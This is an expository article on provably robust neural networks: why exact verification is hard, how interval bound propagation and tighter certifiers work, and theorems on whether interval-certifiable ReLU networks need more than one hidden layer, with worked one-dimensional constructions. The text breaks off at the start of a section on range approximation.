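# Why networks with provable robustness are hard to train, and whether they must be deeper

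## What a robustness certificate is and how networks are trained to earn one

A neural-network classifier takes an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, gives each possible class a score, and answers with the highest-scoring class. When a network is trained in the ordinary way, a very small, well-chosen change to a correctly classified image can often make the answer wrong. Research on provable robustness looks for classifiers that come with a proof, for a given input, that no such change exists. These classifiers are hard to train, and some theorems suggest that they need more layers than classifiers that are robust but have no proof.

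Most of this research concerns ReLU networks. Each layer of a ReLU network multiplies its input vector by a weight matrix W and adds a vector b. Every layer except the last then applies the ReLU, which replaces negative entries with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The layers before the last are called hidden layers, and the network's depth is the number of hidden layers.

### Robustness at a point

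Write f for the network, fⱼ(x) for the score of class j at input x, and t for the correct class. The network is robust at x with radius ε if

fₜ(x′) > fⱼ(x′) for every other class j and every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

The definition covers only the neighbourhood of one input because a global definition would need the correct answer for every possible image, and finding those answers is what the network is for (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2024, *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*).

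The double bars denote a norm, which is a way of measuring distance. Two norms are common. The maximum norm is the largest change in any single coordinate, so the permitted inputs fill a box around x. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of squared changes, so the permitted inputs fill a ball. A radius means little without its norm, because the box and the ball are very different sets in high dimension. For example, an image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, so a corner of the box with radius 0.1 lies at Euclidean distance 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 from the centre.

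One way to test whether a network is robust at a point, which takes little computation, is to attack it. The usual attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts in the permitted region and repeatedly steps in the direction that most increases the network's error. Accuracy under such attacks is called empirical robustness, and it doesn't guarantee that a better attack will fail. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows an image of an eight that the network still classified correctly after 200 steps of PGD with ten random restarts. Exhaustive search then found a permitted change that made the network classify the image as a two.

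Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that a procedure called a certifier proves robust at the stated radius. It therefore depends on both the network and the certifier. For example, one of the 2018 MNIST networks from Gowal and colleagues classified 98.94% of unaltered test images correctly, and 97.89% under attack at maximum-norm radius 0.1. At that radius, a slow, near-exhaustive solver proved that the network was correct and robust on 97.77% of the images, while a fast certifier proved this for 97.08%. The true share is therefore between 97.77% and 97.89%, and the fast certifier missed robust images making up at least 0.69% of the test set.

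### Why exact certification is hard

A certifier is sound if it never certifies a false claim, and complete if it certifies every true one. Either property is easy to get alone, since a certifier can be sound by certifying nothing or complete by certifying everything. Nobody wants to give up soundness, but in practice rounding errors in computer arithmetic can compromise it. The PyRAT tool of Lemesle and colleagues has a mode that guards against this by rounding every operation in the pessimistic direction, though users can switch it off for speed.

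Getting both properties at once takes a lot of computation. Each ReLU is either active (it passes its input on) or inactive (it returns zero). Fixing the state of every ReLU makes the network linear, and a linear function is easy to check over a box. But n ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued in *Reluplex* that no method avoids this difficulty in general, because deciding whether some permitted input produces a specified output is NP-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly.

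Their argument encodes a logic puzzle in a network. In the puzzle, known as 3-SAT, one must set true-or-false variables so that every clause in a list contains at least one true condition out of three. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression

1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

equals 1 if at least one of the three conditions q holds and 0 if none does, and a single ReLU computes it. Add up these values over n clauses, and the network's output can reach n only if some setting satisfies every clause. Anyone who could always find the exact range of a network's output could therefore solve the puzzle. Robustness asks for the absence of a bad input, so certifying it exactly is hard in the mirror-image sense (coNP-hard).

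The original proof had gaps, which Sälzer and Lange repaired in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022). In one, Katz and colleagues needed to force each network input, which is a real number, close to 0 or 1. They required max(0, δ − x) + max(0, x − 1 + δ) to lie between 0 and δ, for a small δ, but x = ½ gives 0 and so meets the requirement. Requiring the sum to equal δ fixes this, because only x = 0 and x = 1 satisfy it.

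Sälzer and Lange found that the problem is NP-hard even with one hidden layer and one output, so shallowness does not make exact certification easy, though depth does make it harder. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) consider networks with d inputs, h hidden layers and at most n neurons in each hidden layer. Such a network can have on the order of n to the power hd linear pieces, and they show that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, checking the pieces one by one is essentially the best general method. The hard cases also do not depend on finely tuned weights. In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) proved that some one-hidden-layer networks remain hard for any sound and complete method even after random noise is added to every weight,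 again under a standard assumption.

These are all worst-case results, and a trained network can be easier to verify. Katz and colleagues' solver proved properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) note that one exact method runs fast on networks trained with certification in mind and much slower on ordinary ones. Extra work during training can therefore reduce the computation needed to certify a network.

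### Intervals, and what they lose

The usual way around the hardness is to keep soundness and give up completeness. Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the simplest certifier of this kind. It starts from the box of permitted inputs and computes, layer by layer, a lower and an upper bound for each neuron. Write a box as a centre μ and a radius r, one entry of each per neuron. For the affine part of a layer the rule is

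new centre = Wμ + b, new radius = |W|r,

where |W| is W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The absolute values are there because an error of up to r in one input, multiplied by a weight w, can push the output by |w|r in either direction, and in the worst case all the pushes add up. For the ReLU, an interval from l to u becomes the interval from max(0, l) to max(0, u). At the end, the certifier compares the lower bound on the correct class's score with the upper bounds on the others. The whole calculation costs about as much as running the network twice.

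Each step is exact for a single neuron, but the bounds become loose because interval arithmetic treats neurons as independent when they are not. In a minimal example from Lemesle and colleagues, x lies between −1 and 1. The difference x − x is always 0, but interval arithmetic subtracts [−1, 1] from [−1, 1] and returns [−2, 2]. The same thing happens in a network if two hidden neurons both compute ReLU(x + 1) and the output is their difference. Each neuron ranges over [0, 2], so the interval bound is again [−2, 2], although the output is always 0.

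*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula for the precision that interval bounds lose across two layers without ReLUs. If every input coordinate has radius ε, the exact output radius is |W₂W₁|ε, multiplied by a vector of ones, while intervals give |W₂||W₁|ε, multiplied by the same vector. Intervals can overestimate the radius because they take absolute values before multiplying the matrices, so positive and negative terms can't cancel. The paper also shows a small ReLU network in which the wrong class's score minus the right one's is at most −0.3 over the whole input box, so the network is robust. The interval upper bound on that difference is 0.6, so certification fails.

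Interval bounds fail on the two-neuron example above because of its weights, not the function it computes. A network with all weights zero computes the same function, and intervals bound it exactly. Two networks can therefore agree on every input while intervals can certify only one of them.

### Tighter certifiers

Better certifiers keep some of the dependence between neurons. Most use a convex relaxation, which replaces the graph of the ReLU with a larger convex region that is easy to optimise over. For a ReLU whose input v lies between −1 and 1, interval bounds show only that the output lies between 0 and 1, which permits a rectangle of area 2 in the plane of inputs and outputs. DeepPoly and CROWN, two names for mathematically the same method, keep one upper line, (v + 1)/2, and one lower line, either 0 or v, which reduces the area to 1. They also carry these lines back through the layers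 to the input, so they bound x − x exactly. The triangle relaxation keeps both lower lines at once, for an area of ½, and no convex region for a single ReLU can be smaller. Multi-neuron relaxations bound several ReLUs jointly. Branch and bound, which is complete given enough time, splits the problem into cases, for instance one where a chosen ReLU is active and one where it is inactive, and continues until a fast relaxation settles each case.

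In the comparison of these methods by Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, the more precise methods need more computation, and the number of constraints in the triangle relaxation can grow exponentially with depth. Precision is also limited when ReLUs are relaxed one at a time. Salman and colleagues spent more than 22 CPU-years computing the best bounds that any such relaxation can give, and the smallest harmful change that an attack could find was still 1.5 to 5 times the radius they could certify. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) proves that multi-neuron relaxations are incomplete too, although they become complete once the certifier cuts the input region into suitable pieces. In practice, the strongest tools combine relaxation with splitting. One of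 them, α,β-CROWN, won the field's yearly competition from 2021 to 2024. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the latest round.

### The Lipschitz certificate

A different kind of certificate needs no box at all. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the most by which its output can change per unit of change in its input. Let the margin at x be the gap between the correct class's score and the runner-up's, and suppose that every difference fₜ − fⱼ has Lipschitz constant at most L. Moving the input by ε lowers each difference by at most Lε, so the correct class stays ahead as long as

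ε < margin / L.

A margin of 0.6 with L = 2 certifies every radius below 0.3. L must use the same norm as the radius, and it must bound how fast the difference between two scores changes. If L instead bounds how fast the whole vector of scores changes, the difference between two scores can change at a rate of up to √2·L in the Euclidean norm and 2L in the maximum norm.

The division is easy once L is known, but Froese and colleagues show that computing the exact constant is NP-hard even with one hidden layer. The standard remedy is to multiply the layers' constants. This gives a sound upper bound because the ReLU never increases the distance between two points, but the bound can be very loose. In the two-neuron network above, each layer has Euclidean constant √2, so the product is 2, although the function is always 0 and its true constant is therefore 0. This is another form of the interval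 problem. One way to avoid a large product is to design every layer to have constant at most 1, which guarantees a sound bound from the start but restricts what the layers can compute.

### Training for the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights, here collected in θ, to make the average loss on the training data small. The loss is a number that is large when the network favours wrong classes. Training for robustness replaces the loss at x by the worst loss near x:

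minimise over θ the average of [ max of loss(θ; x′, t) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε ].

The inner maximum is as hard to find as an exact certificate, so in practice everyone approximates it, from below or from above.

Adversarial training approximates it from below. An attack finds some permitted input x̂ with a high loss, and training minimises the loss there. Certified training runs a certifier, takes its upper bound uⱼ on each difference fⱼ − fₜ, and puts these bounds into the loss as if they were the network's real outputs. With the usual cross-entropy loss this gives

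loss(θ; x̂, t) ≤ worst loss near x ≤ ln(1 + Σ exp(uⱼ)).

The right-hand inequality holds because the cross-entropy increases with each difference. If the right-hand side is below ln 2, about 0.69, the exponentials sum to less than 1, so every uⱼ is negative and the point is certified. Even a tiny value on the left does not certify the point, because a better attack may find a worse input.

Mao and colleagues report that adversarially trained networks usually hold up well under attack but are hard to certify, while training with intervals makes certification easy but severely lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs. Interval training works because the weights adapt to the certifier. In experiments by Gowal and colleagues, the bounds started out very loose and tightened during training. They still had to start with ε = 0 and raise it slowly to the target. Interval training was also faster, taking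 3.5 seconds per pass through the data on a small MNIST network, compared with 8.5 seconds for adversarial training and two minutes for a method with tighter bounds.

### Existence and search

A network may fail to earn certificates because no weights at that depth both solve the task and satisfy the certifier. It may also fail because such weights exist but gradient descent, which follows only the local slope of the loss, does not reach them.

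*On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) includes a short theorem showing that, with a perfect optimiser, tighter bounds could never hurt. If one certifier always gives tighter bounds than another, it certifies every point the looser one does on any given weights, so its own best weights must do at least as well as the looser one's. Yet in actual training, looser bounds often give the better certified network. Whether certifiable weights exist is therefore a separate question from whether training finds them. Better training cannot overcome a theorem that rules out certifiable networks at some depth, but a disappointing training run doesn't show that no certifiable network exists at that depth, and adding layers may not help.

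## Alternating points on a line: one hidden layer is not enough for interval proofs

The effect of depth on certification is easiest to see with one-dimensional inputs, where a reader can check every step by hand. In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) proved that one hidden layer is not enough for interval proofs on a long row of points with alternating labels, provided the network's outputs at those points have a fixed size. With two hidden layers, interval proofs exist for a row of any length.

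### The dataset and the theorem

Points lie on a line at 2, 4, 6 and so on, with labels that alternate between −1 and +1, starting with −1. A network f takes a position x and returns one number, whose sign is the predicted class. The permitted inputs around a point p at radius a form a one-dimensional box from p − a to p + a. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so if a is less than 1, a gap of width 2 − 2a separates neighbouring boxes.

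Mirman and colleagues require two things of the network. At each point its output must be exactly −1 or +1, matching the label. Over each box, the interval bounds on its output must have the right sign throughout. Their Theorem 4.6 says that for any radius a above 0 and up to 1, no ReLU network with one hidden layer can do both on

⌈2/a⌉ + 5

or more points, where the brackets mean rounding up. At radius 0.5 the limit is 9 points, and at radius 0.1 it is 25.

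The number of neurons in the layer makes no difference. By the classical universal approximation theorem, one hidden layer with enough neurons can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as one likes. A wide enough layer can therefore get very close to any function that separates these points, but its interval bounds will still be too loose.

### Why the widths add up

A network with one hidden layer and one input has the form

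f(x) = d + Σ Mᵢ ReLU(Nᵢx + bᵢ).

While neuron i is active, it adds MᵢNᵢ to the slope of f. We call |MᵢNᵢ| the neuron's steepness. As x increases, the neuron switches on and stays on if Nᵢ is positive, or starts on and then switches off if Nᵢ is negative.

Mirman and colleagues prove the theorem by induction on the number of points, tracking how much steepness must accumulate at the two ends of the row. A shorter argument for nine points at radius 0.5 shows how the steepness accumulates.

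The point at 6 has label −1 and lies between two points with label +1. The output falls from 1 to −1 between 4 and 6, so the slope is −1 or lower somewhere in that interval. The output rises back to 1 between 6 and 8, so the slope is at least 1 somewhere there. The slope therefore increases by at least 2 between 4 and 8. Only neurons with a positive output weight Mᵢ can increase the slope as x grows, because they either switch on with a positive slope or switch off with a negative one. So between 4 and 8, positive-weight neurons with a total steepness of at least 2 must switch on or off.

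The same is true between 8 and 12 and between 12 and 16, which brings the total steepness to at least 6. The counted neurons that switched on are all still active at 18, the last point, and those that switched off were all active at 2, the first point. So at one end of the row, the active positive-weight neurons have a total steepness of at least 3.

Suppose that end is 18, where the output is −1. Within the box from 17.5 to 18.5, each active positive-weight neuron can raise the output by half its steepness. The interval upper bound adds up these rises without subtracting the amount by which negative-weight neurons lower the output at the same time. The upper bound is therefore at least −1 + 0.5 × 3 = 0.5, which is positive, so the interval proof fails even if the true output stays at −1 across the box. The same argument applies at 2.

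Every two extra points add at least 2 to the total steepness, and each unit of steepness loosens the bounds less when the radius a is smaller, so the theorem's limit grows in proportion to 1/a. This limit is not the lowest possible. With seven points at radius 0.5, the same count gives a steepness of at least 2 at one end, so the upper bound there is at least 0 and the proof already fails.

### Robustness without the interval proof

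One hidden layer is enough if robustness alone is the aim. In Proposition 5.13, Mirman and colleagues show that any finite set of labelled points on a line has a one-hidden-layer ReLU network that classifies it correctly at every radius below half the smallest distance between points. They build it by placing an upward tent on each point with label +1 and a downward tent on each point with label −1. On the alternating points, the tents add up to a zigzag that crosses zero halfway between neighbours. Between the first and last points, the zigzag is the same function as

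−1 + ReLU(x − 2) − 2 ReLU(x − 4) + 2 ReLU(x − 6) − …

On the box from 3.5 to 4.5, the true output lies between 0.5 and 1, so the network is robust there. The first ReLU ranges from 1.5 to 2.5 and the second from 0 to 0.5, so interval analysis gives bounds of −0.5 and 1.5. The interval proof therefore fails at the second point of the row, and the bounds get wider at each point after that.

### If only the sign counts

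Theorem 4.6 depends on the requirement that outputs be exactly −1 or +1 at the points. An ordinary robustness certificate needs only the right sign. Without the exact-value requirement, one hidden layer is enough for any number of points at any radius below 1. At radius 0.5, for example, the following network works:

−1 + 4 ReLU(x − 2.5) − 20 ReLU(x − 4.5) + 80 ReLU(x − 6.5) − 320 ReLU(x − 8.5) + …

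From −20 onward, each weight is −4 times the one before. The interval bounds are exactly −1 on the first box, 3 to 7 on the second, −29 to −5 on the third and 19 to 123 on the fourth, so every sign is correct. Each new neuron is zero on all the earlier boxes, and on the next box its weight is large enough to outweigh the earlier neurons' contributions.

But the numbers grow very quickly. A row of nine points needs a weight of 81,920, and the output at the last point is about −72,000, compared with −1 at the first. Some growth is unavoidable. Suppose the outputs at the points may have any size between 1 and B. The slope argument still applies, except that the output at an end of the row can be up to B from zero, rather than 1. An interval proof then becomes impossible at around 2B/a + 3 points, so a longer row needs a larger B.

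The theorem therefore limits only one-hidden-layer networks whose outputs stay similar in size along the row. It does not show that one hidden layer is too few for an interval certificate in the ordinary sense. On this dataset, a second layer makes it possible to keep the outputs and weights small.

### How a second hidden layer removes the width

To classify the points at radius 0.5 with outputs of exactly ±1 on every box, a function can stay flat on each box and change value only in the gaps, which have width 1. In the first gap it must rise from −1 at x = 2.5 to +1 at x = 3.5. One hidden layer can produce this rise as the difference

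2 ReLU(x − 2.5) − 2 ReLU(x − 3.5),

which is 0 up to 2.5 and 2 from 3.5 onward. But beyond 3.5 both terms keep growing, and the difference stays constant only because they grow together. On the box from 3.5 to 4.5, the first term ranges from 2 to 4 and the second from 0 to 2. Interval arithmetic treats them as independent, so it bounds the difference by 0 and 4, although the true value is 2. The same loose bound of 0 to 4 comes back on every later box, and each further gap adds another one.

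Baader and colleagues give a different way to write such a step, which puts one ReLU inside another. Their Lemma 7 describes a function that is 0 up to x₀, rises in a straight line to a height h at x₁, and stays at h from there on:

step(x) = h − ReLU(h − (h / (x₁ − x₀)) · ReLU(x − x₀)).

The inner ReLU keeps the function flat to the left of x₀, and the outer ReLU keeps it flat to the right of x₁. By Lemma 8, the interval bounds on this network are exact for every input interval, because interval bounds are exact for a single ReLU. If the interval entering the outer ReLU lies entirely at or below zero, the output is exactly 0, however wide that interval is. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) used an earlier form of the same idea, ReLU(1 − ReLU(−x)), to turn the unbounded ReLU into a bounded step.

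These two lemmas are enough to build a network for the alternating points. At radius 0.5, use one step of height 2 for each gap. The step for the gap after the i-th point is

stepᵢ(x) = 2 − ReLU(2 − 2 ReLU(x − 2i − 0.5)),

and the whole network is

F(x) = −1 + step₁(x) − step₂(x) + step₃(x) − …

Take the first step, which rises between 2.5 and 3.5, and follow the intervals through it:

- On the box from 1.5 to 2.5, the inner ReLU is exactly 0. The outer ReLU receives 2 and returns 2, so the step is exactly 0.
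- On the box from 3.5 to 4.5, the inner ReLU ranges from 1 to 2. The outer ReLU receives an interval from −2 to 0 and returns exactly 0, so the step is exactly 2.
- On the box from 5.5 to 6.5, the inner ReLU ranges from 3 to 4. The outer ReLU receives an interval from −6 to −4 and again returns exactly 0, so the step is again exactly 2.

The inner neuron still has width on every box to the right of the gap, as it would in a one-layer network, but the outer ReLU removes that width before the steps are added. Every step is therefore a single number on every box, and so is their sum. The two ways of writing the steps define the same function but give very different bounds:

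| Box around | True output | Interval bounds, one hidden layer | Interval bounds, two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | −1 to −1 | −1 to −1 |
| 4 | +1 | −1 to 3 | +1 to +1 |
| 6 | −1 | −5 to 3 | −1 to −1 |
| 8 | +1 | −5 to 7 | +1 to +1 |
| 10 | −1 | −9 to 7 | −1 to −1 |

Nine points need eight steps, so each of the two hidden layers has eight neurons. The construction also works for any other radius a below 1. Each step rises from 2i + a to 2i + 2 − a, a distance of 2 − 2a, so the weight on the inner ReLU becomes 1/(1 − a). It is about 1.1 at radius 0.1, 2 at radius 0.5 and 100 at radius 0.99, regardless of the number of points. The outputs at the points are exactly −1 and +1, so these networks do what Theorem 4.6 rules out for one hidden layer.

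The second layer is needed because of interval arithmetic, and a tighter certifier can work with one layer. Baader and colleagues prove that one hidden layer is enough for any piecewise-linear function on a line if a multi-neuron relaxation treats the whole layer jointly.

### Three points and the limiting radius

As the radius approaches 1, the gaps close and the inner weight 1/(1 − a) grows without limit. For each of these two-layer networks, the largest radius provable with intervals is below 1.

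For example, suppose we use the network for radius 0.5 and widen the box around the point at 4 to radius 0.75, so that it runs from 3.25 to 4.75 and reaches into the gaps on both sides. The true output is at least 0.5 throughout this box. But the first step has a lower bound of 1.5 and the second an upper bound of 0.5, so the interval lower bound on F is −1 + 1.5 − 0.5 = 0, and the proof fails. The interval calculation combines the value of the first step at the left end of the box with the value of the second step at the right end, although x cannot be at both ends at once. In general, interval proofs work for the network for radius a at every radius below (1 + a)/2. The network for radius 0.9 has interval proofs up to radius 0.95, although it is robust at every radius below 1.

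Corollary 5.12 of Mirman and colleagues shows that no feedforward ReLU network can classify the points −2, 0 and 2, labelled −1, +1 and −1, with an interval proof at every radius below 1. This holds for any depth and any arrangement of layers, including convolutions and skip connections. Larger outputs do not help either, because the network needs only the right sign.

The corollary is about a single network that must work at all these radii. The step construction provides a network that interval analysis can prove robust at any given radius below 1, but the network is different for each radius. At radius 1, neighbouring boxes share an endpoint where the output would have to be both positive and negative, so no classifier could succeed.

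### Why returning to the same value causes the failure

The proof of the corollary starts by supposing that some network has interval proofs at every radius below 1. Its output is then positive everywhere between −1 and 1, and negative just outside that range. ReLU networks are continuous, so the output must be exactly 0 at both −1 and 1, but not in between.

By Theorem 5.10, if a network gives the same output v at several inputs, then some box strictly inside the range those inputs span has interval bounds that include v. Applying this to −1 and 1 gives an interval from l to u, with −1 < l ≤ u < 1, whose output bounds include 0. That interval fits inside a box around 0 with radius below 1, so the bounds on the larger box also include 0. The network therefore has no interval proof at that radius, which contradicts the starting assumption.

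The simplest network for the three points shows where the extra width comes from. It computes 1 − |x| with two neurons:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

At x = −1 the two neurons have values 0 and 1, and at x = 1 they have values 1 and 0. Their sum is 1 in both cases, so f is 0. At most one neuron can be active at a time, so no input gives both the value ½. But on the box from −½ to ½, each neuron ranges from 0 to ½, and interval arithmetic allows both to equal ½ at once, which would again make the sum 1 and f 0. The interval bounds on f are therefore 0 and 1, while the true output is never below ½. Interval arithmetic can prove this network robust only at radii below ½.

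The proof of Theorem 5.10 applies this idea to a whole network, one operation at a time. If two inputs give the same output, some operation must have mapped different values to the same value. Copying a value or multiplying it by a nonzero constant can't do this, but an addition can if one term rises by as much as the other falls. The midpoints of the two terms then have the same sum, and interval arithmetic allows that combination whether or not a real input produces it. A ReLU can also do it by mapping two negative numbers to 0, but then it maps their midpoint to 0 too. In each case, a value strictly inside the range gives the same result. Lemma 5.9 shows that the interval bounds for a strictly smaller input box already include this value.

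*The Fundamental Limits of Neural Networks for Interval Certified Robustness* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2022), the journal version, makes this theorem its main result. According to its abstract, no network can represent a non-invertible function with interval bounds that are exact everywhere. Taken literally, this is too broad. The step function of Baader and colleagues is not invertible, because it is constant on long stretches, yet its interval bounds are always exact. No network can give exact bounds on every box for a piecewise-linear function on a line that leaves a value and later returns to it. Conversely, Baader and colleagues also prove that every piecewise-linear function that only rises or only falls on an interval has a ReLU network with exact interval bounds.

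### How far the limits reach

In 2021, the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, was about 60%, while ordinary networks classified more than 95% of the test images correctly. Mirman and colleagues offered their results as an explanation for this gap, but the three-point result gives it little support. A classifier needs bounds with the right sign at one chosen radius, not exact bounds on every box, and on the line two hidden layers can provide them at every radius below the limit. The one-layer theorem applies at smaller radii, but only to networks with a single hidden layer and outputs of a fixed size.

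The limits also depend on the activation. Mirman and colleagues note that their theorems extend to bounded activations that never decrease, but that results of the same form do not hold for activations such as the absolute value, which falls and then rises. With |x| as a single neuron, the interval bounds on 1 − |x| over a box from −r to r are exactly 1 − r and 1, so the three points have an interval proof at every radius below 1. However, preliminary experiments by Mirman and colleagues suggested that replacing the ReLU with such activations made networks no easier to train or certify.

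Another design uses neurons that return the maximum-norm distance between their input and a stored vector. On a line, this is the absolute value of the difference between two numbers. The appliedAI research summary *Boosting certified robustness of l infinity distance nets* describes a proof that a shallow network of these neurons can reach perfect robust accuracy on well-separated data when its width equals the number of training examples.

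The three-point proof also assumes that inputs and outputs are real numbers, since it relies on the output passing through exactly 0 at −1 and 1. Computers use floating-point numbers, which have gaps between them, so an output can change sign from one input to the next without ever being 0. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves that this kind of limit disappears in floating-point arithmetic. For any target function on inputs between −1 and 1, rounded to floating-point values, some network has interval bounds that equal the rounded function's minimum and maximum on every box.

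## Networks that intervals can certify exist, but building them is hard

On a line, two hidden layers are enough for interval proofs at any chosen radius short of the limit. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) proves a similar result for any number of dimensions. Every continuous function can be closely approximated by a ReLU network whose interval bounds are close to the function's true range. But the networks in the proof are enormous, and a later hardness result rules out any efficient general method of building such networks, under a standard assumption.

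### The theorem

For any continuous function f on a closed and bounded region of inputs, and any error δ above 0, there is a ReLU network whose lower and upper interval bounds on every box B in the region are within δ of the minimum and maximum of f over B, respectively.

A single input is a box of width zero, so the network's output is also within δ of f at every point. This pointwise guarantee is the classical universal approximation theorem, and the bounds on all boxes of positive width are new.

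If f is positive for one class and negative for the other, and stays more than δ away from zero on the box around each input of interest, then the network's interval bounds have the right sign on all these boxes. With more than two classes, the same argument applies to each class's score minus the highest score among the other classes.

The function f can itself be a trained network. If a slow, complete verifier can prove that network robust on many inputs, another network exists that is about as accurate and intervals can certify it on about as many inputs. Baader and colleagues conclude that when certified training doesn't find such a network, either the network being trained was too small or the optimiser failed.

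### Slices instead of cells

A natural first attempt at a proof uses a weighted sum of bumps that is close to f at every point but has poor interval bounds. It divides the input region into small grid cells and gives each cell a bump, a function that is 1 on the cell and 0 a little way outside it, weighted by the value of f on its cell. On a box that covers a hundred cells, each of their bumps ranges from 0 to 1, and interval arithmetic adds up the hundred weighted ranges as if they were independent.

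Baader and colleagues instead cut the range of f into horizontal slices of height δ/2. For each slice k, they build a small network nₖ whose output always stays between 0 and 1. Its interval bounds must satisfy two conditions:

- They are exactly 1 on every box where f stays at least δ/2 above the top of the slice.
- They are exactly 0 on every box where f stays at least δ/2 below the bottom of the slice.

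The whole network is the minimum of f plus δ/2 times the sum of all the nₖ.

On a box where f ranges from l to u, slices well below l contribute exactly 1 and slices well above u contribute exactly 0. Slices well inside the range contribute anything from 0 to 1, which is correct because f crosses them. Intervals can therefore lose precision only in the few slices next to l and u, and the error at each end is at most δ, the height of two slices.

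One of the paper's examples uses f(x) = 3x − x³ for x between −2 and 2, with δ = 1.6 and five slices of height 0.8. On the box from −1 to 1, f takes every value from −2 to 2, and the interval bounds are −2 and 1.2. The upper bound is below f's maximum because the network only approximates f. The network's top slice never switches on, since f never reaches 2.8.

### Why the construction needs so many bumps

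To build nₖ, Baader and colleagues use a grid so fine that f changes by at most δ/2 across a cell. For every box on which nₖ has to be 1, they put a bump on the smallest grid rectangle that encloses the box. They then add up the bumps and cap the sum at 1 by computing 1 − ReLU(1 − sum).

Bumps on single cells would not be enough here either. On a box that straddles two neighbouring cells, each bump may drop to 0 somewhere, so the interval lower bound on their sum is 0 even if the true sum never falls below 1. A bump on the rectangle made of both cells is exactly 1 throughout the box. The remaining bumps can only add to the sum, and the cap removes whatever they add, along with the width of its interval, as the outer ReLU did in the step function on the line.

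Covering every rectangle makes the network very large. With ten cells along each axis, 55 intervals start and end on grid lines, so m inputs give 55ᵐ rectangles. That is 3,025 rectangles for two inputs and about 10¹³⁶⁴ for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. If f has a fixed Lipschitz constant, halving the error δ doubles both the number of slices and the number of cells along each axis. Doubling the cells multiplies the number of rectangles by about 4ᵐ.

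### The minimum gadget

A rectangle in m dimensions has 2m faces. For each face, the bump uses a ramp that is 1 on the inner side and falls steeply on the outer side. The bump is the ReLU of the smallest ramp, so it is 1 only where all the ramps are 1. A ReLU network can compute the smaller of two numbers as

min(x, y) = ½ [ReLU(x + y) − ReLU(−x − y) − ReLU(x − y) − ReLU(y − x)].

The first two terms add up to x + y and the last two subtract |x − y|. To find the smallest of 2m ramps, the network takes the smaller of each pair, then repeats this with the results until one remains.

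Interval bounds on this formula are loose. If x and y both range from 0 to 1, so does their minimum, but the interval bounds are −1 and 1. A loose upper bound is the bigger problem, because a bump must have an upper bound of exactly 0 on boxes away from its rectangle. If one ramp has a value d below 1 and the other ranges up to 1, the upper bound on their minimum can be as high as (1 + d)/2, halfway from d to 1. Each further round of comparisons can halve the bound's distance to 1 again.

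Baader and colleagues compensate by making the ramps steeper. In two dimensions, each ramp falls from 1 to −7 across one cell. Two rounds of comparisons can raise the upper bound to −3 and then to −1, and the final ReLU turns that bound into exactly 0. With 784 inputs, the ramps must fall to −4,095.

The rounds of comparisons also make the network deeper as the number of inputs, m, grows. Wang and colleagues calculate that one bump needs 10m − 3 ReLUs in 3 + log₂ m layers, and the cap adds another layer. A network with 784 inputs therefore needs 14 hidden layers, after rounding up. The depth does not depend on f or δ.

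### Six layers for any number of inputs

Wang and colleagues removed the dependence on dimension and extended the theorem to many other activations. They call an activation squashable if it never decreases and levels off at two different finite values on the far left and far right, or if copies of it can be combined into a function that does. The sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, qualifies directly. The ReLU does not level off on the right, but the combination

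t(1 − t(−x))

does. With the ReLU as t, it is 0 up to x = −1, rises to 1 at x = 0 and stays there. The same formula works for softplus, ln(1 + eˣ), which is a smooth version of the ReLU. The result rises from 0 towards ln(1 + e), about 1.31.

Multiplying the input by a large number squeezes the rise into a narrow strip, which gives an approximate step. The difference of two such steps is close to 1 on an interval and close to 0 away from it. To test whether an input lies in an m-dimensional rectangle, Wang and colleagues add up one such indicator per coordinate and use another step to check whether the total is close to m. If one coordinate is clearly outside, the total is at most about m − 1 and the result is close to 0. Intervals bound this sum well because each indicator depends on a different coordinate, so the terms can vary independently.

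The test needs two layers of steps, regardless of the number of inputs, and capping the sum for each slice needs a third. The full network therefore has three hidden layers with an activation such as the sigmoid, and six with the ReLU, since each step takes two ReLUs. Mirman and colleagues say the paper uses two hidden layers, but that is the depth of the test for a single rectangle.

So interval certification does not in principle require great depth. Six hidden layers are enough to approximate any continuous function in any number of dimensions, with arbitrarily close interval bounds. Each rectangle also needs fewer ReLUs, 4m + 2 for m inputs, which is 3,138 instead of 7,837 for 784 inputs. But the number of rectangles still grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

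### Approximating a network's range

To find out whether a more efficient construction is possible, Wang and colleagues studied a simpler problem, which they call range approximation. The task is to find, to within δ, the minimum and maximum output of a network over all inputs, where the inputs and output lie between 0 and 1.

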